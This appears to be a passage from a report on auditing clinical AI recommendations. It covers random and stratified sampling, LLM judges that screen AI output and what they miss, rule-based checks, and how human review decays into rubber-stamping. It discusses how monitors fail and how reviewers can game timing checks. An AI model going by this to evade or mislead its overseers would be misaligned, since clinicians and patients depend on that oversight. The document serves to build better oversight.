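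No correction can help with a type of error that the reviewer never catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions, points out that when a judge reports no errors, its record puts no limit on the true error rate unless people also check independently. Similarly, in the lisinopril renewal, a reviewer who never opens scanned letters has zero sensitivity to that error, and 10,000 clean checks would not reveal it.

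Slower checks are usually worth the time in an audit, even though quick ones may catch more errors per hour. Suppose a quick check takes three minutes and catches 30% of serious errors, while a slow one takes ten minutes and catches 60%. On average, an hour of quick checks would catch as many serious errors as six perfect checks (20 × 0.3), and an hour of slow ones as many as 3.6 (6 × 0.6). But quick checks seem the better use of time only if the errors they miss are a random mix. In practice they probably miss the same kinds repeatedly, such as errors that can be found only by opening a letter or reading the transcript.

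### Drawing the sample

All of these formulas depend on random selection. In a simple random sample, every recommendation has the same chance of being selected. To draw one, the practice exports a numbered list of the month's recommendations and uses a random number generator to pick from it. The first 20 of the month are not a random sample, and neither are 20 that a clinician considers typical. Clinicians should not know in advance which of their cases an auditor will check, because they may take more care with those.

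A slightly different method, sampling at a fixed interval, spreads the checks more evenly. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI decisions, sorted the events in each group by case and took them at a fixed interval from a random starting point, so one hospital admission rarely contributed two. It also stored the list and the random seeds so others can verify that nobody picked convenient cases. A practice can do the same by sorting its 200 recommendations by patient, choosing a random number from 1 to 10, and taking every tenth recommendation starting at that number.

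### Checking risky cases more often

A simple random sample may include very few of the recommendations that could do the most harm. Stratified sampling divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a tool made 2,000 recommendations in a quarter: 200 were high-risk, such as renewals of drugs that require blood tests, and 1,800 were routine. The practice checks 100 from each group.

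| Group | Recommendations | Checked | Serious errors found | Recommendations each check represents | Estimated serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Routine | 1,800 | 100 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 9 | | 34 |

To estimate the overall error rate, the practice has to weight each group by its real size. Each high-risk check represents two recommendations and each routine check represents 18, so the estimate is 34 errors in 2,000, or 1.7%. Dividing the nine errors by the 200 checks would give 4.5%, which is far too high because half of the checks went to the high-risk group, which makes up a tenth of the recommendations.

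More than half of that estimate comes from a single routine error. One error in 100 checks is compatible with a rate between 0.2% and 5.4%, so the routine group could contain from 3 to 98 serious errors. The overall rate is about as uncertain as it would be after 200 simple random checks, but the practice learns more about the high-risk group. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about 20 high-risk recommendations, and one or two errors among them would not establish that the group's error rate was around 8%.

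The best split depends on the purpose. To estimate the overall rate, the practice should move about 50 checks from the high-risk group to the routine group, which would narrow the margin of error by about 13%, but it should leave them where they are if the aim is to find and fix dangerous errors. A poor split can require about twice as many human reviews for the same precision. In an example from Kim (2026), *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, an LLM judge rates everything and people review a sample from two groups. The best split needs 94 human reviews, while a poor one needs 195.

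Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had to weight a real sample in this way. One model answered cardiology questions, and a second checked each claim in the answers against the guidelines. The researchers had the first model judge 300 of the claims that the second had accepted, and it disputed 11. A physician then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdicts, and found three errors among the disputed claims and two among the other 89. That is five errors in 100 claims, or 5%, but disputed claims made up 11% of the physician's sample and only 3.7% of the 300 claims. Weighting for that difference lowers the estimated error rate to 3.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

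### Complaints and escalations

A practice should also review recommendations after a complaint, an unexpected hospital visit or an escalation. These triggered reviews are often the quickest way to find a serious error, but a practice cannot calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

Complaints alone do not show how often a tool makes serious errors, because the share of errors that patients report can vary. For example, two practices might each have 2,000 recommendations and ten complaints, and each might find four serious errors when it reviews the complaints. If patients in the first practice notice and report half of all serious errors, its tool made eight, a rate of 0.4%. If patients in the second report only one in twenty, its tool made 80, a rate of 4%. The second tool's error rate is ten times the first's, but both practices find errors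 in 40% of the complaints they review. That percentage applies only to the complaints, not to all 2,000 recommendations.

The same problem affects reviewers who search for failures, for example by first checking recommendations for patients with kidney disease and then concentrating on the kinds of cases where they find errors. Zhou and colleagues explain that cases chosen this way cannot be used to test average performance. Reviewers can use them to show that a tool fails in a particular group, sometimes with as few as 20 observations if they use a statistical method designed for the purpose. But a tool that passes a targeted test is not necessarily safe, because the reviewer may have checked the wrong groups.

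A practice can include triggered cases in an overall error rate if it reviews all of them as a separate group and takes a random sample of the rest. Suppose 50 of 2,000 recommendations led to a complaint or an escalation, and 10 of those contained serious errors. The practice also checks 150 of the other 1,950 at random and finds one serious error. Because it checked one in 13 of that group, the error counts as 13. The estimated total is 23 serious errors in 2,000 recommendations, or about 1.2%, compared with 20% among the triggered cases alone. Complaints can arrive weeks later, so the practice needs a fixed date for deciding which group a case belongs to.

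### Cases where the AI raised no concern

A practice that checks only the cases the AI marks as doubtful will miss the errors the AI fails to recognise. If a renewal system approves 900 requests and escalates 100, reviewing only the escalations may show that many were unnecessary, but it will not reveal any unsafe approvals. The woman on lisinopril would be among the approvals. Checking only doubtful cases would also miss the Penda visits that were marked green but in which physicians still found diagnostic errors, about a fifth of the total.

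Warnings are still useful for deciding where to look. In the cardiology study, disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as undisputed ones. But there were so many more undisputed claims that they contained about two thirds of the estimated errors. These errors were easy to overlook. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another turned a weaker recommendation into a strong one. Masimov and colleagues estimate that 452 of the 14,274 claims accepted across the whole experiment could be wrong, though the interval runs from 95 to 963.

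Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a way to combine the two kinds of checking. An expert reviews every decision where the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and a random sample of the rest. If the sample is 5%, each error found in it counts as 20. The system adjusts the threshold as the expert finds errors, to keep the share of all errors that escape review near a chosen target.

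Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works however the errors arise. A small practice can use the design but can't rely on the guarantee, which is weak when errors are rare. The possible gap between the target and the actual share of escaped errors includes a term equal to 1 divided by the product of the spot-check share and the number of errors. With 5% spot checks, that term alone is still 10 percentage points after 200 errors. A tool with a 2% error rate would make that many errors in 10,000 recommendations, which would take a practice with 200 recommendations a month more than four years. The guarantee also assumes that the expert corrects every error they review, and clinicians fall well short of that.

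US laboratories have long had to check results that raised no concern. In a cervical smear test, a trained screener examines cells from the cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. A federal rule (42 CFR 493.1274) requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners judge negative. Laboratories must select these cases at random, include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and finish the review before reporting the results.

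The rule also requires a senior specialist to confirm every smear that a screener considers abnormal. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must do a triggered review of all her available negative smears from the previous five years. A medical practice could similarly review a patient's earlier AI recommendations whenever it finds a serious error in a recent one.

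The 10% figure is less useful as a model than the rest of the rule. Screeners may examine up to 100 slides a day. At half that pace, a full-time screener would examine 1,000 a month, and if nearly all were negative, colleagues would re-examine close to 100. A practice that checked 10% of 200 recommendations would check only 20.

Re-examining 10% of negatives also protects few patients directly. Even if the second screener caught 80% of the missed abnormalities in that 10%, the laboratory would prevent only 8% of all misses. The larger benefit is that the laboratory learns how accurate its screeners are. The regulation requires laboratories to compare each screener's results with the overall figures and to use the re-examinations when setting individual workload limits. A spot check of AI recommendations similarly measures the error rate, and patients benefit if the practice acts on the result.

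### Errors that come in clusters

The formulas treat every check as independent, but errors in recommendations for the same patient or clinician are often related. If the woman on lisinopril renews every 90 days and nobody enters the scanned result, several renewals in a row may be wrong for the same reason. The tool may also give worse recommendations all year to a clinician who writes very short notes. Ten checks from that clinician's patients therefore reveal less about the whole practice than ten checks spread across ten clinicians.

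Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect. For m checks per clinician, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is 0 if results from the same clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks. When planning their trial, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. With the same design effect, 300 checks that found no errors would be equivalent to 200 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to 1.5%. If the reviewer also catches only 30% of errors, the 300 checks are equivalent to roughly 60, and the limit is about 5%.

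The trial's figure was for treatment failures. AI errors could cluster more strongly, because one cause can affect many patients. For example, if every letter from one hospital arrives as a scan, the renewal system will miss all of that hospital's results. Sorting the list by clinician and then by patient before taking every tenth recommendation spreads the checks across clinicians and patients. The practice should also make sure that the sample includes every site and outside laboratory.

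Some practices will want to compare individual clinicians as well. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) applies the 10% re-examination to each screener separately, so that no one's work escapes review. But 300 clean checks divided among ten clinicians leave only 30 for each. Even with perfect reviewers, the upper limit on any one clinician's error rate would be about 10%, which is too high to show that their patients are receiving safe recommendations.

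## Can another AI system do part of the checking?

Few small practices can manage 300 careful reviews, let alone 300 for each clinician. Software can read every recommendation cheaply, so a practice might give part of the work to an LLM judge. The practice sends the judge the patient's record, the recommendation and a scoring form that defines each score. The judge returns scores, usually with a short reason, or just flags the recommendation if it is unsafe. For the lisinopril renewal, it might return a 2 for factual accuracy and quote the high potassium result, but only if the practice had included the scanned letter.

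*Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges, cites a study in which a judge took 22 seconds to evaluate each record summary and physicians took about ten minutes. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), clinicians' ratings cost $9.17 per answer, while those from the most expensive AI judge cost about $0.12. At those prices, rating 200 recommendations a month would cost about $1,830 with clinicians and $24 with the AI judge.

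The scores depend heavily on which model does the judging, though. Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The closest judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient than the clinicians, and GPT-5 was much harsher. If a practice switched from Gemini to GPT-5, its tool's scores would drop sharply even if the tool had not changed. Practices should therefore not treat a judge's raw scores as an error rate.

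A practice can use an AI judge to screen every recommendation, to choose cases for human review, or to make an error rate estimated from human reviews more precise. Screening requires the most accuracy from the judge, because nobody looks at the recommendations it passes. If the judge only chooses cases, clinicians can still check a random sample of the rest. If it helps estimate the error rate, clinicians' ratings correct for its mistakes.

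### Screening every recommendation

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six LLM judges on errors planted in the work of AI agents. The agents looked up results and proposed orders in a simulated health record. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check.

When given the full sequence of actions and the record's responses, the judges flagged 71% to 96% of the flawed runs and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct ones. The table applies the rates for four of the judges to 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which contain serious errors.

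| Judge | Serious errors flagged (of 20) | Sound recommendations flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 19 | 137 | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 | 29 | 37% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 14 | 10 | 59% |

Because serious errors are rare, most flags from three of the four judges would be false alarms. Still, a clinician who opened only the cases Gemma flagged would check 46 instead of 1,000 and find 17 of the 20 errors (85%), if the clinician recognised every real one. In quick review, clinicians seem to catch only 30%. But a practice shouldn't expect the same performance on its own recommendations, because Ghafouri's tasks were short and each planted error broke a clear rule.

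Judges have performed less consistently on errors that arose naturally. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested them on letters from a German university hospital to cancer patients, in which experts had marked the harmful errors. Judges found between 13% and 90% of these errors, depending on the model and the instructions. The best missed 10% (confidence interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges can help select texts for human review but should not work unsupervised.

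A judge can also reach high sensitivity by flagging many safe answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a safety judge that caught every answer most physicians considered unsafe. But it flagged 44% of the 120 answers, while most physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe, so 15% of its flags were right. Its perfect sensitivity was measured on only about eight unsafe answers.

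Medical training did not make the judges better in either of the studies that tested it. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma, gave the lowest result in the German study. In Ghafouri's study, it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

### Judges and missing information

Most severe errors in AI recommendations are omissions, which LLM judges detect poorly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from visit notes and gave judges each note with the visit transcript. They tested eight versions of a judge, varying the instructions, answer format and number of votes. The judges ranked the flawed note below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (chance is 50%).

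Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Rewording the question and adding votes did not produce a usable detector. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each appeared in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

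The second version is an improvement but still a weak screen. If 16 of the 20 serious errors in 1,000 recommendations were omissions, it would catch about six of the 16 and flag about 60 sound recommendations. These rates come from visit notes, and recommendations could be easier or harder to check.

Ghafouri's judges did much better on one kind of omission, skipped laboratory checks, flagging 95% of them. This is probably because the tasks specified which result the agent had to look up before placing an order. A practice can make its own judge's task similarly specific by turning the reviewer's written list of questions into separate checks. For lisinopril, "What is the date of the latest potassium result from any laboratory?" should work better than "Is this renewal safe?"

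### Choosing cases for human review

A judge can also help clinicians decide which answers to check first. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues used this approach to check the answer key of a test in which AI systems calculate medical risk scores. An AI system first audited the 1,047 answers and flagged 27% as probably wrong. Five copies of the same model then recalculated each score from the patient's case without seeing the original answer. The researchers accepted a new answer if at least four copies agreed, or in some cases three with a near match.

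Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, in most cases without seeing either version. They agreed with the recalculated answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The AI system had found real problems, but its answer was wrong in about a quarter of the 50 cases.

A practice could copy the design by having a second AI system write its own recommendation from the record before receiving the first system's. The cases where the two differ most would go to a clinician. Clinicians would still need to check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

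### Sharpening an estimate from human reviews

To combine human and machine ratings, Kim has an AI judge rate every recommendation and clinicians rate a random sample. Kim uses the clinicians' ratings to interpret the judge's, and checks the judge's ratings to see whether the sample happened to contain too many doubtful cases.

For example, an AI judge flags 80 of 1,000 recommendations, and clinicians review 100 of the 1,000 chosen at random. Ten of those 100 are flagged, and the clinicians find serious errors in three of the ten and in one of the 90 unflagged cases. The reviews alone give an estimated error rate of 4%, but the sample has too many flagged cases, 10% compared with 8% overall. Applying the rate of 3 in 10 to all 80 flagged recommendations and 1 in 90 to the other 920 gives an estimate of about 34 serious errors, or 3.4%.

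How much precision this adds depends on R², which measures how well the judge's ratings predict the clinicians'. It is the square of the correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. An R² of 0 means that the judge's ratings are useless for prediction, and an R² of 1 means that they predict the clinicians' ratings perfectly. If the judge rates N recommendations and clinicians review n of them, Kim's formula can be arranged as:

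n* = N / [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

Here n* is the number of human reviews that would give the same precision without a judge. With 1,000 recommendations and 100 human reviews, N/n − 1 is 9. If R² is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 100 reviews with the judge give the same precision as about 182 without it.

| R² | What 100 human reviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 137 |
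| 0.5 | 182 |
| 0.7 | 270 |

The benefit of adding more machine ratings soon levels off. If the R² between the judge's ratings and the human reviewers' ratings is 0.5, 100 human reviews combined with any number of machine ratings can give an estimate no more precise than 200 human reviews alone would.

A practice has to estimate R² from a pilot, and that estimate may be wrong. If the pilot gives 0.7 and the true value is 0.3, the practice will expect the precision of 270 reviews but get that of 137, so its margin of error will be about 40% wider than planned. The estimated error rate will still not be systematically too high or too low, because the clinicians review a random sample of cases. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or trying a range of values. This matters a lot for rare errors. If 2% of cases contain a serious error, a pilot of 50 will include about one, and the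 estimate of R² will depend largely on whether the judge flagged that case.

R² will probably be low for serious errors. If Gemma performed as it did in Ghafouri's test and 2% of recommendations contained serious errors, its R² would be only about 0.3. The judge that caught the most errors, gpt-oss 120B, would have an R² of about 0.1 because its flags would be mostly false alarms. With its help, 100 human reviews would give an estimate only as precise as 110 reviews without it. The smaller gpt-oss 20B misses more errors but raises few false alarms, and with its help 100 reviews would be as precise as nearly 160. The best judge for screening may therefore be a poor choice for estimating an error rate.

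Kim's method also assumes that the human ratings are correct, and that assumption can be badly wrong. In *Judge-dependent safety gains*, one physician reviewer labelled 5.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 87.8% in another, with nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers. The researchers excluded the second set of ratings, because no formula would have corrected the estimate if they had kept it.

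### The MedJUDGE review

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies published up to January 2026. Agreement between AI judges and clinicians was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation tasks and 0.64 to 0.79 for benchmark questions. It was as low as 0.47 for complex reasoning, which is closest to judging a treatment plan. These ranges are only roughly comparable because the studies used different measures of agreement. Clinicians also disagree with one another on such tasks. In one large benchmark, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of AI judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

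The gaps in testing are more worrying than the low scores. Of the 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, and 13 involved no human experts. Only one examined whether scores changed with a patient's race, sex or income. None tested whether a judge stayed consistent over time, distinguished minor errors from dangerous ones, or considered the individual patient's history. A practice needs to know all three before it lets a judge screen prescriptions.

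The MedJUDGE framework, which Li and colleagues propose in response, includes thresholds for monitoring a judge:

| Proposed rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Investigate if results on a fixed set of test cases move more than 5% from the baseline | No clinical evidence given |
| Hold a formal review if people override more than 15% of verdicts | No clinical evidence given |
| Recalibrate periodically, for example every quarter | Judgement, since guidelines change |
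| Keep the checking system's error rate below 30%, 10% or 5%, depending on clinical risk | 30% comes from disagreement among physicians in one benchmark; the lower limits are judgement |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not been validated, and some of the numbers could mislead. The judges in Ghafouri's study gave the same verdict on a repeated case 93.4% of the time, so chance alone could cause a shift of more than 5% on a small set of test cases. The strictest error limit, 5%, is a worse problem because a judge could meet it without catching any errors. If 2% of recommendations contain serious errors, a judge that passes every recommendation is wrong only 2% of the time. A practice should set separate limits for missed errors and false alarms.

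### Shared blind spots

The main objection to LLM judges is that they may have the same gaps as the systems they grade, which Li and colleagues call "shared ignorance". If two models learned the same outdated dosing advice, one will recommend it and the other will approve it, and their agreement will look like good performance.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company's model family, which may reduce bias towards a model's own family. In Williams and colleagues' study, Gemini and GPT-5 both gave somewhat higher ratings to answers from their own families, although clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians even more strongly. But in the German study, every judge favoured AI-written summaries over human ones, and some did so more than the model that had written them. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text. Li and colleagues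 cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

For the same reason, adding judges helps less than it might seem. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which Li and colleagues assume for models of one family, the vote is wrong about 11% of the time. In Ghafouri's test, the best single judge's flag rate was 81 percentage points higher for flawed runs than for correct ones, and combining all six judges raised the difference to about 85 points. Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from a panel. In the Rwandan study, the best panel matched clinicians on five criteria instead of four.

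Access to the source record makes a much larger difference. When Ghafouri's judges were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Including the agent's actions helped, and adding the record's responses widened the gap between flawed and correct runs by another 39 percentage points. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made the judges worse at detecting misreported values. A practice should therefore send the judge the original results and letters and leave out the tool's explanation.

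Even when they had the evidence, the AI judges caught only about half of the misreported values. In nine of 40 reviewed cases that the judges had passed as safe, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record. A practice can guard against this by asking the judge for a separate accuracy score and sending every mismatch to a clinician, whatever the overall verdict.

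Rule-based checks avoid the problem of shared training. They use ordinary software to compare an order with written limits, such as a maximum dose, a list of dangerous drug combinations or a required blood test. The same order gets the same result every time, and a clinician can read the rules and correct them.

Ghafouri's results show how well rules and judges can complement each other. The figures are the percentages of planted errors that each method caught.

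| Planted error | Rule-based check | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors, including types not listed | 71% | 87% |

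Together they caught 97%. The rules had an advantage because Ghafouri had used the same check to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them. In a real clinic, some prescriptions break a general rule for a good reason. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current, which is manageable for renewals of a few dozen drugs but much harder for open-ended advice about a new symptom.

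Rules also depend on the quality of their data. A rule that requires a normal potassium result within the past year would approve the lisinopril renewal based on the old result in the laboratory table. A better rule would send a renewal to a clinician whenever an outside letter has arrived since the last result in the table. This rule doesn't depend on the letter's contents, but it only works if staff record the date the letter arrived.

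## How can a practice keep clinician review from becoming a formality?

Sending a renewal to a clinician whenever an outside letter has arrived protects the woman on lisinopril only if the clinician opens the letter. Most clinicians would open the first one, but after 200 letters that changed nothing, some will glance at the summary and approve the renewal. Reviewers miss many errors even in experiments that last an hour or two, and daily work gives them more reasons to look less carefully.

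### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

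Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

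The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is probably true, but clinics also have interruptions and queues, which could explain some of the misses.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets in the rare condition appeared 2% to 5% of the time, which is close to the error rates a practice might expect from its AI tool. People could tell targets from non-targets about as well when targets were rare, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This change was about as large in professionals as in novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results,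 so the true effect is probably somewhat weaker.

If the same thing happens with AI recommendations, more medical training won't fix it. A reviewer may know that a potassium of 5.9 is dangerous and still approve a doubtful renewal because earlier ones nearly always turned out fine.

All of these studies used images, but a reviewer of text has to compare what is on the screen with facts stored elsewhere. The closest evidence on text comes from studies of fraudulent emails, and it is mixed. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, notes that earlier research had found more misses when such emails were rare. In an experiment with real emails, however, Wei found no significant difference in misses whether fraudulent ones made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total. The prevalence effect is therefore a plausible risk for reviewers of AI recommendations,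 but the mammography figures may not carry over.

### Why approving is easier than rejecting

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when AI rarely errs, and that over-reliance is a particular danger when time is short or workload is high. AI's fluent writing probably adds to the problem. A colleague's hurried note often looks hurried, which prompts a second look, but an AI draft reads equally well whether or not the model was given the latest blood test results.

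In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants checked more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. It is sensible for people to adjust how carefully they check, but this works only when they judge the stakes correctly, and the lisinopril renewal looks like one of the least risky items in the queue. Some participants had also stopped checking properly without noticing at the time.

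Disagreeing with the AI can take more work and carry more risk than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the specialist has to reassure the patient, document the decision and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool was right. Prescription renewals have the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Suppose approving a renewal takes five seconds, and rejecting one takes four minutes because it requires a note and a phone call. A clinician who has 30 renewals left at the end of the day and doubts about five of them can go home about 20 minutes earlier by approving those five anyway.

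### Mass sign-off at Cigna

The best-documented example of review turning into a formality concerns insurance payments, not treatment. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large US health insurer. A computer compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

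Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that reviews happen after patients receive care, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A congressional committee later asked the company for documents, and The Hospitalist reports that two of its health plan members sued. The software matched codes against a list and was not an LLM.

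Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, or 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, which is nearly 30 doctors working full-time for two months. Even conscientious doctors could not have properly reviewed the cases in the time they spent. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never have come back to the doctor who signed. A practice can create the same conditions on a small scale with an "approve all" button and a weekly report on who has the shortest queue.

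### Reading the override rate

Such rubber-stamping is hard to detect from the override rate, the measure many practices would use. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides only 2% of them and so looks much like someone who approves nearly everything. The table shows five hypothetical reviewers, each of whom reviews 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Override rate | Errors caught |
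|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 2% | 20 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 20 | 2% | 0 or 1 |
| Catches 30% of errors and rejects 14 sound recommendations | 20 | 2% | 6 |
| Catches 30% of errors and changes nothing else | 6 | 0.6% | 6 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The third and fourth reviewers catch the same number of errors, but the third looks more than three times as active.

The override rate is even less useful when a reviewer sees few recommendations. If 2% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer who handles 50 a month will have nothing to override in 36% of months. A run of 150 approvals is more suspicious, since a perfect reviewer would produce one only 5% of the time. But if the tool's error rate is really 0.5%, that figure rises to 47%. A falling override rate may also mean that the vendor has improved the model.

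A target for overrides would make review worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject sound recommendations. A long run of approvals by one clinician, or a sudden change in their approval rate, is a reason for a colleague to read some of their cases.

### Review time, and how people can game it

Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can open a scanned letter, find the potassium result and compare it with the medication list in four seconds, so a four-second approval of the lisinopril renewal shows that the reviewer did not check the letter on that occasion. A long review time shows much less, since the clinician may have left the review open while answering the phone. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said even a long interaction with an AI could be mindless, and the researchers found no single behaviour that reliably indicated good oversight.

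Average review time can hide rushed approvals. If a clinician approves 38 renewals in four seconds each and leaves two more open for ten minutes each over lunch, the average is 34 seconds. A better measure is the share of reviews that were too short for the necessary reading. The practice can set a minimum time for each type of review by timing a few careful ones.

Once clinicians know about a 30-second minimum review time, some will wait 30 seconds and click. Software can also record whether the reviewer opened the letter or the laboratory result. A clinician is less likely to create that record by accident, but one in a hurry can open a letter and close it without reading it. These logs are most useful if the practice does not reward or punish anybody based on them alone.

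Faster review is not necessarily less accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A practice that judged the display by speed or by staff confidence would have called it a success. To learn whether a change helps, the practice has to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

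### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is unreliable and that work should be designed to support it. One way to do this is to show reviewers where to look.

Qazi and colleagues tested this in their second trial, with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues: a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

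Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) produced the rating. According to the trial's registration, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models gave 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, an average confidence of 80% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

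Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which faulty advice had lowered physicians' scores in the team's first trial, though the two trials used different models. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, the difference on those cases would be about 15 points.

This is the most direct evidence for any remedy, because it comes from physicians working with LLM advice. But the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they do not show what physicians did when the light itself was wrong. The physicians also saw the reminder and the light together, so the result cannot show whether the light was worth adding. The light requires three extra model ratings for every recommendation, while the reminder requires almost no resources. The session allowed about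 12 minutes per case, far more than a clinician spends on a renewal, and was too short to show whether people start to ignore the lights after a few months.

The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it is. GPT-5.1 helped to rate the recommendations, and a model is less likely to flag a mistake it would make itself than one somebody else inserted. Li and colleagues call this problem shared ignorance.

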